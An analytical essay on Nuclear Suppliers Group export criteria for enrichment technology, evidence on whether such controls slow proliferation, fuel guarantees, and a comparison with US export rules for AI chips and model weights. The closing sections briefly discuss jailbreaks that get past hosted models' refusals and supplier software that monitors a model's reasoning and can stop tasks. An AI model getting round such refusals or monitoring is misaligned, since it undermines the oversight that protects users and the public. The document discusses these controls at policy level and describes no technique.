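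Suppliers have continued to bring foreign enrichment technology into the United States. Orano, the successor to Areva's fuel business, announced in 2024 that it wanted to build a centrifuge plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. If the plant uses machines from the Enrichment Technology Company, they would be protected under the Paris agreement that governments drew up for the abandoned Eagle Rock project. The criteria of paragraph 6 would not apply, because the United States is a nuclear-weapon state.

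### The group since the invasion of Ukraine

Russia remains a member of the NSG, although its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 set it against most of the other member governments. The group has 48 members, as it did in 2016, and has continued its routine work. It has an Argentine chair for 2025–26, and the IAEA published a new account of its activities in 2026.

The war makes two parts of that work harder. Denial notifications go to every member, so a government that stops a Russian front company from buying dual-use goods would inform Moscow by reporting the denial. Russia and Ukraine are both members, as are the United States and China, so any of them can block a change to the Guidelines.

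The 2016 edition of the Guidelines repeated the main conditions in paragraphs 6 and 7, and the Arms Control Association still quoted the 2011 wording on the Additional Protocol as the group's rule in September 2026. The United States would need every other member's agreement to relax that wording for Saudi Arabia, as it needed for India's exemption in 2008. It can avoid asking by treating the Saudi inspections as an "appropriate" alternative to the Protocol, or by disregarding the Guidelines.

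## Whether the rules have slowed the spread of the technology

Several countries have acquired enrichment or reprocessing technology since the suppliers published their first Guidelines in 1978, but hardly any bought it openly from a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. That looks like a success for export controls, though it is much harder to attribute to the 2011 rules. Some researchers doubt that controls on the technology can achieve much at all.

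### Who gained the technology, and how

The table combines McGoldrick's account of which countries built plants with data from *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig 2009), a statistical study of nuclear assistance between governments.

| Country | What it gained | Main route |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Enrichment | Stolen European designs and smuggled parts, then Chinese help |
| Iran | Enrichment | Centrifuge technology from Pakistan |
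| North Korea | Enrichment | Centrifuge technology from Pakistan |
| Libya | Centrifuge parts, but no full-scale plant | Centrifuge technology from Pakistan |
| Iraq | Some enrichment, until 1991 | Its own work, with dual-use goods from Germany and elsewhere |
| India | Enrichment | Its own work and purchases abroad |
| Argentina | Enrichment | Mostly its own work |
| Brazil | Enrichment | Mostly its own work, alongside a licensed transfer from West Germany |
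| Japan | Enrichment and large-scale reprocessing | Its own centrifuges, and licensed French help with reprocessing |

Viski's finding that no country gained the capability by openly importing it from a supplier rests on case studies of India, Iran, Iraq, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. All six had nuclear weapons or were suspected of seeking them, so they had reason to buy in secret. Brazil, which she did not include, is harder to reconcile with the finding. West Germany belonged to the group, and Kroenig dates its enrichment and reprocessing assistance to Brazil from 1979, a year after the IAEA published the Guidelines. The finding still holds because Brazil's working centrifuges came from its navy, not from the experimental German process.

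Kroenig also records that France helped Egypt with reprocessing from 1980. McGoldrick's 2011 list of countries with reprocessing plants does not include Egypt, so this assistance did not produce a lasting capability either.

Hibbs describes the record more cautiously. He writes that since 1978 members have not "willingly" transferred the technology, "with very few exceptions", and that most of the exceptions were transfers to countries that already had it. His account is safer to rely on because it allows for the cases of Brazil and Egypt, the help that Russian organisations reportedly gave Iran in the 1990s, theft, and German companies' sales of dual-use equipment to Iraq.

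In Kroenig's list of recipients, the suppliers change around 1980. Between 1971 and 1980, six countries began to receive help from France, Italy or West Germany, all three of which were in the group by 1978. Four more countries (Iran, Algeria, Libya and North Korea) began to receive help between 1980 and 2000, when his data end. Their suppliers were China and Pakistan, neither of which was a member at the time.

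This is the best evidence that restraint among the members reduced open supply, but the Guidelines were only one cause. France and West Germany had already stopped offering reprocessing plants under American pressure, and McGoldrick notes that under American law, any country that supplied or received the technology risked losing economic and military aid.

### What the 2011 text can take credit for

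Every country in the table had its technology before June 2011. By then, members had largely avoided selling enrichment and reprocessing technology for about 30 years. McGoldrick describes President Bush's proposed ban of 2004 as an attempt to formalise a moratorium that they had "quietly adhered to". The new paragraphs 6 and 7 therefore set conditions for sales that were already rare.

Almost no country was trying to buy the technology, either. In May 2011 McGoldrick knew of no member that planned to transfer it to a new country in the foreseeable future. Uranium was fairly cheap and existing plants had ample capacity, so a country with a few reactors could buy enriched fuel for less than it would cost to make. With so little demand, there would have been few sales even without the rules, so the lack of sales doesn't show that the rules worked.

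Better evidence would be a sale that a supplier refused because of paragraph 6, or a government that changed its behaviour to qualify. Outsiders could easily miss refusals, because they are confidential and a government that expects one may never apply. Changes in behaviour should be easier to see, but so far there is little sign of them. India has not joined the NPT, and at the end of 2024 Brazil and Argentina still had no Additional Protocol. Saudi Arabia negotiated the possibility of an American plant without accepting an Additional Protocol.

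McGoldrick himself gives most of the credit to diplomacy and interdiction, citing the reprocessing sales of the 1970s, Russia's dealings with Iran, and the shipment to Libya. Rules can help diplomacy because a diplomat can point to a text that the other government has accepted. But US pressure over the reprocessing sales in the 1970s succeeded before the group had published any rules.

### Does outside help lead to the bomb?

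The case for restricting transfers depends on the assumption that countries receiving sensitive technology are more likely to build weapons. Kroenig tested this with yearly data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as having received "sensitive" assistance if another state had helped it design or build a bomb, given it a significant quantity of weapons-grade material, or helped it build an enrichment or reprocessing plant. He dated a country's acquisition of the bomb to its first nuclear test or, if it did not test straight away, to its first deliverable weapon.

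Kroenig suggests that assistance could help a recipient by giving it a design that already works, reducing its mistakes, lowering its costs and leaving other governments less time to intervene. In 1958 Israel had only a small research reactor. France then built it a larger reactor and a reprocessing plant, trained its scientists and gave it a bomb design. Israel had a weapon by 1967, and by the time American intelligence understood the programme, the United States had few options left.

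Kroenig's statistical test used a Cox model, which estimates how much a factor multiplies the risk that a country without the bomb will acquire it at a given time. His main model controls for income, industry, military rivalries, alliances with nuclear-armed states, democracy and trade. The intervals in the table were calculated from his published coefficients and standard errors.

| Countries compared | Number | Risk with assistance, relative to risk without | 95 per cent interval |
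|---|---|---|---|
| All, with controls | 156 | 8.1 times | 2.3 to 28 |
| Only those with weapons programmes | 18 | 4.4 times | 1.1 to 17 |
| Recipients matched with similar non-recipients | 48 | 12.8 times | 1.7 to 96 |

The estimated effect is large in all three comparisons, but the intervals are so wide that its size is very uncertain. Only nine countries acquired the bomb in the period, and three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received sensitive assistance. Kroenig reports in a note that the result holds if he removes any one of the three but loses statistical significance if he removes any two.

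The effect of assistance is also hard to separate from the recipient's wish for a bomb. *Exporting the Bomb*, a companion paper by Kroenig, found that the supplier's strategic position best explains who provides the technology, and a supplier that wants to strengthen a friend against a common enemy will probably choose one that is keen on a weapon. Kroenig matches countries with similar incomes, industries and rivals, but cannot match them by how badly their leaders wanted the bomb. Limiting the comparison to countries with weapons programmes partly addresses this problem and roughly halves the estimated effect.

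The study is a poor guide to the sort of sale that paragraphs 6 and 7 allow. France gave Israel a bomb design as well as a reprocessing plant, and China gave Pakistan a bomb design and highly enriched uranium. Neither deal resembles the sale of an inspected, black-box enrichment plant. Nine of the 12 recipients, including Japan and Brazil, had no nuclear weapon by 2000. (North Korea tested one in 2006, but with plutonium from its own reactor.)

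The political scientist Alexander Montgomery had already questioned in 2005 how much assistance helps. According to Kroenig's summary, he argued that recipients still struggle without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that comes from long experience. Kroenig replies that suppliers can provide some of this too. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan until the enrichment plant they were assisting was fully operational. If both are right, a supplier's engineers may matter more than its drawings, which supports the black-box condition's limits on what a buyer's staff can learn.

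Another of Kroenig's results supports the group's decision to single out enrichment and reprocessing. Countries that had received foreign help with a research or power reactor were no more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, and in some versions of the model they were less likely. He suggests that the NPT's bargain may be working, with governments giving up weapons in return for help with nuclear energy.

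### Can a country build centrifuges alone?

Industrial capacity had a much bigger effect than foreign assistance in Kroenig's main model. A country that made its own steel and could generate more than 5,000 megawatts of electricity had about 31 times the risk of acquiring nuclear weapons as a country without that capacity. Export controls can do little to limit industrial capacity, and more countries pass the threshold as they grow richer.

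In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) concludes that nearly any state could now build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help and without materials that exporters can control. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former adviser to the State Department, studied the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many developing countries could arguably match today. In his view, access to the technology stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s.

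His explanation is that the technology needed for a weapon has barely changed, while the skills and industry of most countries have improved for half a century. According to MIT News, he also concludes that today's non-proliferation policies would not have stopped past centrifuge programmes. If he is right, a determined government does not need the transfers that paragraphs 6 and 7 restrict.

A country that wants a bomb also has less use for a modern centrifuge than a commercial company does. Urenco has to compete on price, so its centrifuges must be efficient and run for years. A weapons programme can tolerate waste and breakdowns because it needs only a small amount of highly enriched uranium. The secrets that black-box supply protects are therefore worth most to a commercial rival, though they would also help a government that wanted a smaller plant that was easier to hide.

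Iraq's experience is hard to reconcile with Kemp's argument. Kroenig writes that between 1981 and 1991 Iraq tried centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods before settling on electromagnetic separation, and spent billions of dollars without getting a bomb. It had oil money, a determined government and European suppliers of dual-use goods. A badly run programme can fail to build a machine that a good engineering team would find simple.

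Defenders of controls can accept most of Kemp's history and still argue that delay is worthwhile. Viski argues that export controls were never meant to be a complete solution and only make the job "one step harder", so a would-be nuclear state needs more time and money. If Glaser is right that outside help has saved centrifuge programmes only a few years, denying that help might delay a programme by about as long. The delay would be of little use if nobody used it, but in the 1970s a much shorter one would have been enough for American diplomats to talk South Korea out of its reprocessing plant.

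Controls can also reveal what a government is doing. A country that cannot buy a plant openly has to look for parts, which others may notice, as British officials did when Pakistan tried to buy inverters. A government that applies for a licence has to explain the purchase, and using a front company instead gives other governments good reason to be suspicious.

This argument applies best to countries that still need to import. If a country can make centrifuges at home from ordinary materials, as Kemp believes, customs officers will have no orders to trace. Governments would then have to rely on inspectors and intelligence agencies, which would make the Additional Protocol more valuable than any restriction on sales. Paragraph 6(c) encourages countries to adopt one only if they want to import.

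Kemp wants governments to do more to address the reasons countries seek nuclear weapons. His evidence supports this, because if nearly every country could build a centrifuge plant and only a few have built a bomb, most of the others must be choosing not to. Kroenig's data also give some support to the idea that motives matter. In most of his models, countries with a long-standing military rival were more likely to acquire the bomb, and countries with a nuclear-armed ally were less likely to.

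Jenkins observes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the American nuclear community has argued since 1945 about whether to concentrate on supply or demand. He doubts that Kemp's article will settle the matter. The two approaches can be combined, but they compete for money and diplomatic attention, and the NSG spent seven years on two paragraphs about supply.

### Fuel guarantees

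A government may want an enrichment plant because it fears that foreign suppliers will cut off its fuel. Iran can cite its experience with Eurodif, a French-based enrichment consortium. In 1974 it lent Eurodif $1 billion and expected to buy 10 per cent of the output. After its revolution it tried to withdraw, and the two sides fought over the money for years. McGoldrick recounts that a 1991 ruling required France to repay the loan and left Iran with a small share, but France said it would not deliver any enriched uranium.

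Fuel guarantees are meant to remove this motive. McGoldrick describes four that governments had set up or approved by 2011:

- The United States set aside up to 17 tons of highly enriched uranium from its military stocks, to be diluted into reactor fuel. By Glaser's figures, this would run one large reactor for about 17 years.
- Russia put 120 tons of low-enriched uranium in reserve at Angarsk, for release at the IAEA's request.
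- The IAEA's Board approved a fuel bank under the agency's own control in December 2010. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, had offered $50 million towards it in 2006.
- Under a British scheme, supplier governments would guarantee not to stop their enrichment companies from serving a customer that kept its non-proliferation commitments.

Only the American reserve requires its customers to refrain from enrichment and reprocessing. This condition secures a commitment in return for the fuel, but it also revives the complaint that suppliers want to take away other countries' rights. The other three schemes avoid the complaint because they require no such commitment, so a country can use them and still build an enrichment or reprocessing plant.

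All four schemes insure against political or commercial interruptions, and none covers a country that loses its supply because it has broken non-proliferation rules. This exclusion is sensible, but it means a fuel bank offers little reassurance to a government that expects to be accused of breaking those rules.

McGoldrick expected fuel guarantees to bring modest benefits, mainly to small countries with little experience of the fuel market. He did not think they would sway governments that wanted energy independence, hoped to sell enrichment themselves or wanted the option of a bomb. Even in those cases, he thought, reliable fuel supplies would make it easier for other governments to ask why a country still wanted its own plant. On this view, a fuel bank can reveal a country's intent much as an export control does, but without blocking any transfers.

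He thought that taking back used fuel would be a stronger incentive. The market already supplies fresh fuel reliably, but no country had opened a permanent disposal site for used power-reactor fuel, and small countries have particular trouble finding a place for one. A supplier that leased fuel and later removed it would solve this disposal problem for its customers. Removing the fuel would also weaken the case for reprocessing as a way to reduce waste, and it would leave less plutonium in the customer's hands.

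Russia was the only country offering this in 2011, and it had agreed to take back the fuel from Iran's reactor at Bushehr. Elsewhere, voters who do not want domestic nuclear waste stored nearby are unlikely to accept foreign waste. McGoldrick therefore recommended starting with limited quantities from countries that had small programmes or were in unstable regions.

His advice on fuel reserves has fared better than his advice on waste. The IAEA opened its fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2017 and stocked it in 2019. Russia remains the main country willing to take back used fuel from the reactors it sells. The reserves have not ended interest in national plants. South Korea still wants to enrich uranium, and so does Saudi Arabia, which does not yet have a power reactor.

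## Eligibility rules for AI chips and models compared with paragraph 6

When the NSG rewrote paragraph 6, hardly any government was trying to buy an enrichment plant. Many more want advanced artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2025, the United States issued rules on which countries could buy the chips needed for advanced AI, and in what quantities. It withdrew the rules four months later, before they took full effect, but they are still the closest equivalent to paragraph 6 for AI.

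### What AI suppliers can withhold

Companies train frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, on very large numbers of specialised chips. Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. A supplier can withhold the chips, the machines that make chips, or the weights. It can also refuse a service, such as renting out computing power or letting customers use a model that stays on the supplier's computers.

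A supplier can cut off a service at once. Chips stay with the buyer, although newer ones soon outperform them. Model weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model indefinitely. Supplying weights is therefore closer to handing over centrifuge drawings than to selling a sealed centrifuge.

Advanced AI chips come from very few suppliers, according to O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024). The American company Nvidia sells the leading chips, and TSMC in Taiwan made about 90 per cent of advanced AI chips at the time. The Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to print them. The United States and its democratic allies accounted for more than 90 per cent of the value of the supply chain. A group of chip suppliers could thus be much smaller than the NSG, though it would need Taiwan, which is not an NSG member. A group to control models would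 also need China, where companies publish the weights of strong models for anyone to download.

### The American framework of January 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion a week before President Biden left office. The framework sorted countries into three groups. The table is based on BIS's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial* (2025) and, for the number of countries, on Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025).

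| Destination | Advanced chips | Weights of the most advanced closed models |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies | No licence needed | No licence needed for companies based in these countries |
| About 120 other countries | Licence needed; BIS would normally approve until the country reached its limit, then refuse | Licence needed, unless the exporter was based in the United States or one of the 18 allies |
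| China and others under a US arms embargo | Licence needed; BIS would normally refuse | Licence needed, with no exception |

The 18 allies, listed in BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and 12 countries in western and northern Europe. Among the governments that had argued over the 2011 nuclear rules, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Spain were on the list, while Argentina, Brazil, South Africa, Switzerland and Turkey were not.

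BIS set the limits in total processing performance (TPP), its measure of computing speed. According to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Designed to Protect American* (2025), each country in the middle group could import up to 790 million TPP, enough for about 50,000 advanced chips. India and Latvia, for example, had the same limit. A government could get its limit raised, to at most double, by making commitments to the United States, but BIS's list of governments that had done so was still empty in late January 2025.

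Small orders did not count towards the limit. Companies could also apply for an authorisation to build data centres without a licence for each shipment. Those based in the United States or the 18 allies could build almost anywhere, but had to keep at least 75 per cent of their chips in those countries and no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. Companies from the middle group could get authorisation for particular countries, with an allocation of their own. Applicants had to meet security standards covering their owners, staff and supply chains, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The standards included FedRAMP High, which the US government uses for sensitive cloud services.

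Unlike paragraph 6(a), the diffusion framework named the countries it favoured. Its authorisation for companies came closest to the NSG's approach, because it depended on how the applicant ran its data centres. A Brazilian company that ran its data centres carefully could have built up more computing power in Brazil than the national limit allowed, regardless of how US officials viewed the Brazilian government.

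The framework was also the first American rule to control model weights, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations, including foreign ones trained on chips made with American technology. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model when a better one is freely available. An open release by a Chinese company could therefore remove less capable American models from control.

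### Objections and withdrawal

Turkel writes in *US AI Leadership Needs Smarter Controls* that critics, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called the tiers unrealistic and unenforceable. They argued that the limits would keep American companies out of important markets. Turkel adds that Latvia, Estonia and Lithuania, all NATO allies in the middle group, raised concerns.

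Defenders replied that most of the world's AI data centres were already in the United States and the favoured countries, so the limits would affect few others. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* rejects this argument. Malaysia was on course to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates all had AI plans that depended on getting more computing power. Governments without enrichment plants had made a similar complaint about the ban President Bush proposed in 2004. In both cases, the United States treated a country's current lack of a technology as a reason to limit its future access.

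The Carnegie Endowment wanted to keep the tiers but repair them. It recommended giving India, Israel and Poland better terms and using chips as leverage in deals with countries aligned with neither Washington nor Beijing. It warned that tighter controls would cut American companies off from foreign markets, while lifting controls on every country but China would allow large-scale smuggling to continue.

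On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the framework. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) claimed that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. BIS stopped enforcing the framework but did not formally repeal it. A year later the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, found that the announcement counted as a rule that BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) concluded that the framework was still legally in effect.

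Unlike the NSG members without plants, who could veto Bush's ban, the countries in the middle group could not veto the framework. But they had the support of American chip companies, which wanted to sell to them, whereas enrichment companies had shown little interest in selling plants to newcomers. The United States could also drop the framework without asking any other government, which no NSG member can do with paragraph 6.

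### What governs exports in late 2026

At first the Trump administration promoted sales. In July 2025 the president ordered a programme to export packages of American hardware, models and applications to "allies and partners worldwide", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes the Export of American AI Technologies* (2025). In January 2026 BIS began to consider sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. As Pillsbury (2026) explains, the US government was to receive a 25 per cent fee, so it now earns money when it approves a sale.

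Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips, but by then they could apparently rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, partly to serve these customers.

A new American rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It repealed the diffusion framework and left these controls in place:

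- **Destination.** Exporters already needed a licence to send advanced chips to about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The rule added Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for recipients that have American headquarters. Exports to the United Arab Emirates also need a licence unless only preapproved companies take part, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains.
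- **Nationality of the buyer.** Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another arms-embargoed country need a licence wherever they operate. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this applies to their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).
- **Remote use.** An exporter needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to such companies. This includes computing power used by a third party to train or provide models for them.

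No American export rule of this kind now covers model weights, because the November rule removed the 2025 control.

The threshold for remote use is low, at 12 million TPP. That is about 760 chips at the rate used for the 2025 limits, or 1.5 per cent of what one middle-group country could have imported. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026).

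The legal basis is less certain. BIS had previously advised that export controls did not cover computing power provided as a service, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally Rescinds* (2026). BIS now maintains that a 2023 rule already covered some of these arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past arrangements "contestable".

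BIS chose the five new countries because it thought chips sent there might be diverted. Private buyers can bring a whole country under suspicion, as with the warning in paragraph 6 about refusals of dual-use goods. BIS can add more countries to its list, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The headquarters test is easier to apply than most of paragraph 6(a), though tracing the ultimate owner can take some work. Like Bush's ban, it has the drawback that good conduct cannot change the result, so a Chinese hospital company that has never broken a rule needs the same licence as a supplier to the Chinese army.

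### Proposals that borrow from nuclear supply

O'Keefe, a former OpenAI employee, took the name "Chips for Peace" from "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civil nuclear technology. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core of his group, and most states willing to accept its terms could join. Members would make three commitments:

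1. They would regulate frontier AI at home to common safety standards.
2. Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
3. They would use export controls and other tools to stop non-members from developing or obtaining high-risk systems.

In return, poorer members could choose from benefits such as cash, reserved computing power, cheaper access to models and help adapting them to local needs. A member that broke the rules could be expelled and lose access to frontier chips and software.

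Under O'Keefe's plan, the United States would have to regulate its own AI companies before it could ask Malaysia to do the same. This goes well beyond paragraph 6, which sets conditions for buyers but not for the sellers' own programmes. The requirement would partly answer the kind of complaint about double standards that Brazil made when it resisted the Additional Protocol.

O'Keefe also sees the danger that McGoldrick and Viski found in the NPT. A state could join, receive chips and weights, then leave and keep them. He thinks benefits must be generous enough to attract members without making it worthwhile to defect, but he does not claim to know how to design them. Sharing access to a model on the supplier's computers would be safer than sharing its weights, because the supplier could cut off access.

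Later proposals are narrower. The Washington research institute CNAS (2025) recommended partnerships with particular countries. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates would get secure data centres, with safeguards to keep them from overtaking the United States in computing power. CNAS also wanted to give other countries access to useful AI applications so that they would have less reason to build their own frontier computing capacity. Nuclear suppliers likewise offer fuel guarantees so that countries have less reason to build their own enrichment plants.

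An amendment proposed in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 dealt only with suppliers (House Rules Committee, 2026). It was meant to get allied countries to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. Those countries would refuse exports to certain chip factories by default and require a licence even to service machines there. This resembles the London talks of 1975, in which exporters tried to stop buyers from playing suppliers off against each other, but the amendment would offer recipients nothing in exchange.

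Governments have also begun to join American-led AI arrangements without settling who should qualify for what. In January 2026 Israel and Qatar joined the same American-led framework within 48 hours of each other, according to the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026). If countries as far apart politically as these want to join, access to AI gives the United States bargaining power, whatever conditions it sets.

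### Paragraph 6(a) rewritten for AI

The table turns each of the six nuclear criteria into a condition for buying large numbers of advanced chips or receiving the weights of a frontier model.

| Nuclear criterion | Version for AI | Is there a body that could verify it? |
|---|---|---|
| (i) Party to the NPT and in full compliance | Party to a treaty against the most dangerous uses of AI and in full compliance | No. There is no such treaty |
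| (ii) No open safeguards case at the IAEA | No unresolved finding that the country has hidden or misused a large data centre | No. No international agency inspects data centres |
| (iii) Adheres to the Guidelines and has reported on its export controls | Applies the suppliers' rules to its own exports and has reported on its controls | In part. Suppliers can read the country's laws, but nobody collects such reports for AI |
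| (iv) Agreement with the supplier on peaceful use, permanent safeguards and resale | Agreement on forbidden uses, access for inspectors and resale | In part. The supplier can check the agreement, but not reliably how the buyer uses the chips |
| (v) Physical protection to an agreed standard | Data centres and weights protected to an agreed standard | Yes. Auditors already assess cloud services against standards such as FedRAMP High |
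| (vi) International safety standards and conventions | Developers in the country follow agreed safety standards for frontier AI | No. National institutes can test models, but governments have not agreed on detailed standards |

The first two criteria matter most in the nuclear version, and they are the hardest to apply to AI chips and models. Without a treaty or inspectors, neither Malaysia nor a supplier could establish whether Malaysia's record was clean. The supplier would have to treat either every country or no country as meeting these criteria. It would then probably rely on its own intelligence and its opinion of the government, much as the NSG's subjective criteria would have allowed. The American list of 18 allies makes more sense given this problem, because alliances are at least public.

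Only one criterion has working auditors, and it applies to the company that runs a data centre rather than the country where the data centre is located. Eligibility rules based on evidence may therefore suit companies better than governments. The 2025 authorisations for data centres took this approach, but the November 2026 rule abolished them.

The November rule requires exporters to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone in China owns or controls them. If the data centre will not provide enough information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And Data* (2026). This gives data centres a strong reason to keep good records, but they are still reporting on themselves. The reports on export controls that paragraph 6 accepts have the same weakness.

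### A bargain and an inspectorate

The most important of the NSG's criteria concern whether buyers are keeping promises they made under the NPT. Governments have made no comparable promises about AI, so suppliers would have to offer them something in return for accepting limits. O'Keefe's benefit-sharing is an attempt to create such a bargain.

A country refused AI chips also has no equivalent of Article IV to cite. Refusal is therefore legally simpler, though the protests of 2025 showed that it is no easier politically. A group made up only of chip suppliers would be easier to accuse of being a cartel than the NSG is, because nearly all its members would be sellers.

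Building an inspectorate would take longer than drafting criteria. O'Keefe notes that nuclear inspection took decades to develop. IAEA inspectors can measure uranium, account for it and test how far a plant has enriched it, but using an AI chip leaves no such physical trace, and the chip looks the same whether a company uses it to translate documents or to plan cyberattacks. O'Keefe hopes that devices built into chips could one day confirm how a buyer has used them without revealing the buyer's secrets, but nobody knows how well such devices would withstand a government that wanted to defeat them.

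O'Keefe compares AI chips with highly enriched uranium but admits that chips have far more harmless uses. An enrichment plant is a closer match because it is also equipment with both civil and dangerous uses. But a country without an enrichment plant can buy reactor fuel. It is much less clear that a country without advanced chips could buy all the computing it needs from foreign data centres, so wrongly refusing it chips could do more harm than wrongly refusing it an enrichment plant.

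### Open models and Chinese chips

Eligibility rules for weights have a more basic problem, because a government that fails every criterion can still download a strong open model from China without getting a licence or making any promises. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models were about four months behind closed ones. The 2025 framework exempted closed models once an open one caught up, so at that rate a new closed model would have stayed under control for only about four months.

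One reply is that even a short delay can be useful. If a new model is unusually good at finding flaws in software, companies could spend four months using it to repair their own systems before attackers have anything similar. But this only works if the delay begins when the model is released and someone uses the time. Paragraph 6 was written for sales that take years to negotiate. If officials spent four months deciding whether a country could receive a model's weights, an open equivalent might appear before they finished. Four months is also an average, and the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

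Limits on chips can slow a national AI programme even when model weights are free, because chips are much harder to make than models are to copy. Kemp's argument that nearly any state could build a basic centrifuge does not apply to advanced AI chips, which depend on machines from a single company. A government that has downloaded a model still needs large numbers of chips to serve it to millions of people or to train a better one. Limits on chips do much less against a small group that wants to misuse an open model, because the group needs only enough computing power for itself.

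This reply also depends on China, which O'Keefe warned in 2024 was trying to build its own chip industry. He said that success would seriously weaken his plan unless China were admitted. China already belongs to the NSG, but admitting it to an AI group that worked by consensus would be harder, because China could then veto export controls aimed mainly at it.

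## Using an AI model without receiving it: hosted access compared with black-box supply

A company can sell the use of an AI model without handing over the weights. The model runs on computers the supplier controls, and customers send requests and receive answers over the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their strongest models through this kind of hosted access. It is the closest AI equivalent of a black-box enrichment plant, but the supplier keeps even more because the customer doesn't receive a machine, even a sealed one.

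### What each side holds

Under paragraph 7(b), suppliers should avoid transferring enabling technology "as far as practicable". An AI company would struggle to argue that keeping its technology secret is impracticable, because it already normally provides hosted access. Suppliers should also seek an agreement against copying, and the company's terms of service serve that purpose.

The table also includes an intermediate arrangement, in which the supplier puts the weights in a secured data centre in the recipient's country.

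| Question | Black-box enrichment plant | Hosted model | Model in a secured local data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the user receive? | A working plant and its uranium | Answers | Answers, with the weights on local soil |
| What does the supplier keep? | Designs and manufacturing knowledge | Weights, training methods and computers | Training methods, and the weights while security holds |
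| Who maintains the system? | The buyer runs it; the supplier replaces machines | The supplier | The supplier or a company it trusts |
| Who looks for misuse? | IAEA inspectors | The supplier | The supplier, if the host government allows it |
| What happens if supply stops? | The plant runs until its machines wear out | The user loses the model at once | The user loses the model, unless the host can take control of it |

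IAEA inspectors are independent of the company that sold the plant, but the seller of a hosted model does the monitoring itself and can see much more than they can. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get round the model's safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company uses software that monitors GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task partway through. OpenAI warns that this will sometimes interrupt legitimate work. A foreign bank or ministry that uses such a model has to let an American company examine what it is doing, and it has no neutral inspector to appeal to.

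Suppliers also train hosted models to refuse dangerous requests, a rough equivalent of the 20 per cent enrichment limit. A hosted customer cannot alter the model but can look for a "jailbreak", a way of getting past its refusals. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet prevent jailbreaks completely. But a supplier that discovers one can repair the model for every customer at once, which a centrifuge manufacturer cannot do with machines it has already delivered.

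### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general sale. The model was general-purpose, but so good at programming that it had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in important software. An attacker could use the same skill to break into systems, so Anthropic wanted defenders to have it first.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names the launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model through Anthropic or the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in credits for its use.

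In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), each organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, which the announcement did not list, and had to have software on which a successful attack could be catastrophic. For most of them, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

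Anthropic selected organisations mainly by how much they needed the model, whereas the criteria in paragraph 6(a) concern a country's record and promises. Anthropic's approach is closer to the test of a credible rationale that the NSG dropped to satisfy Turkey.

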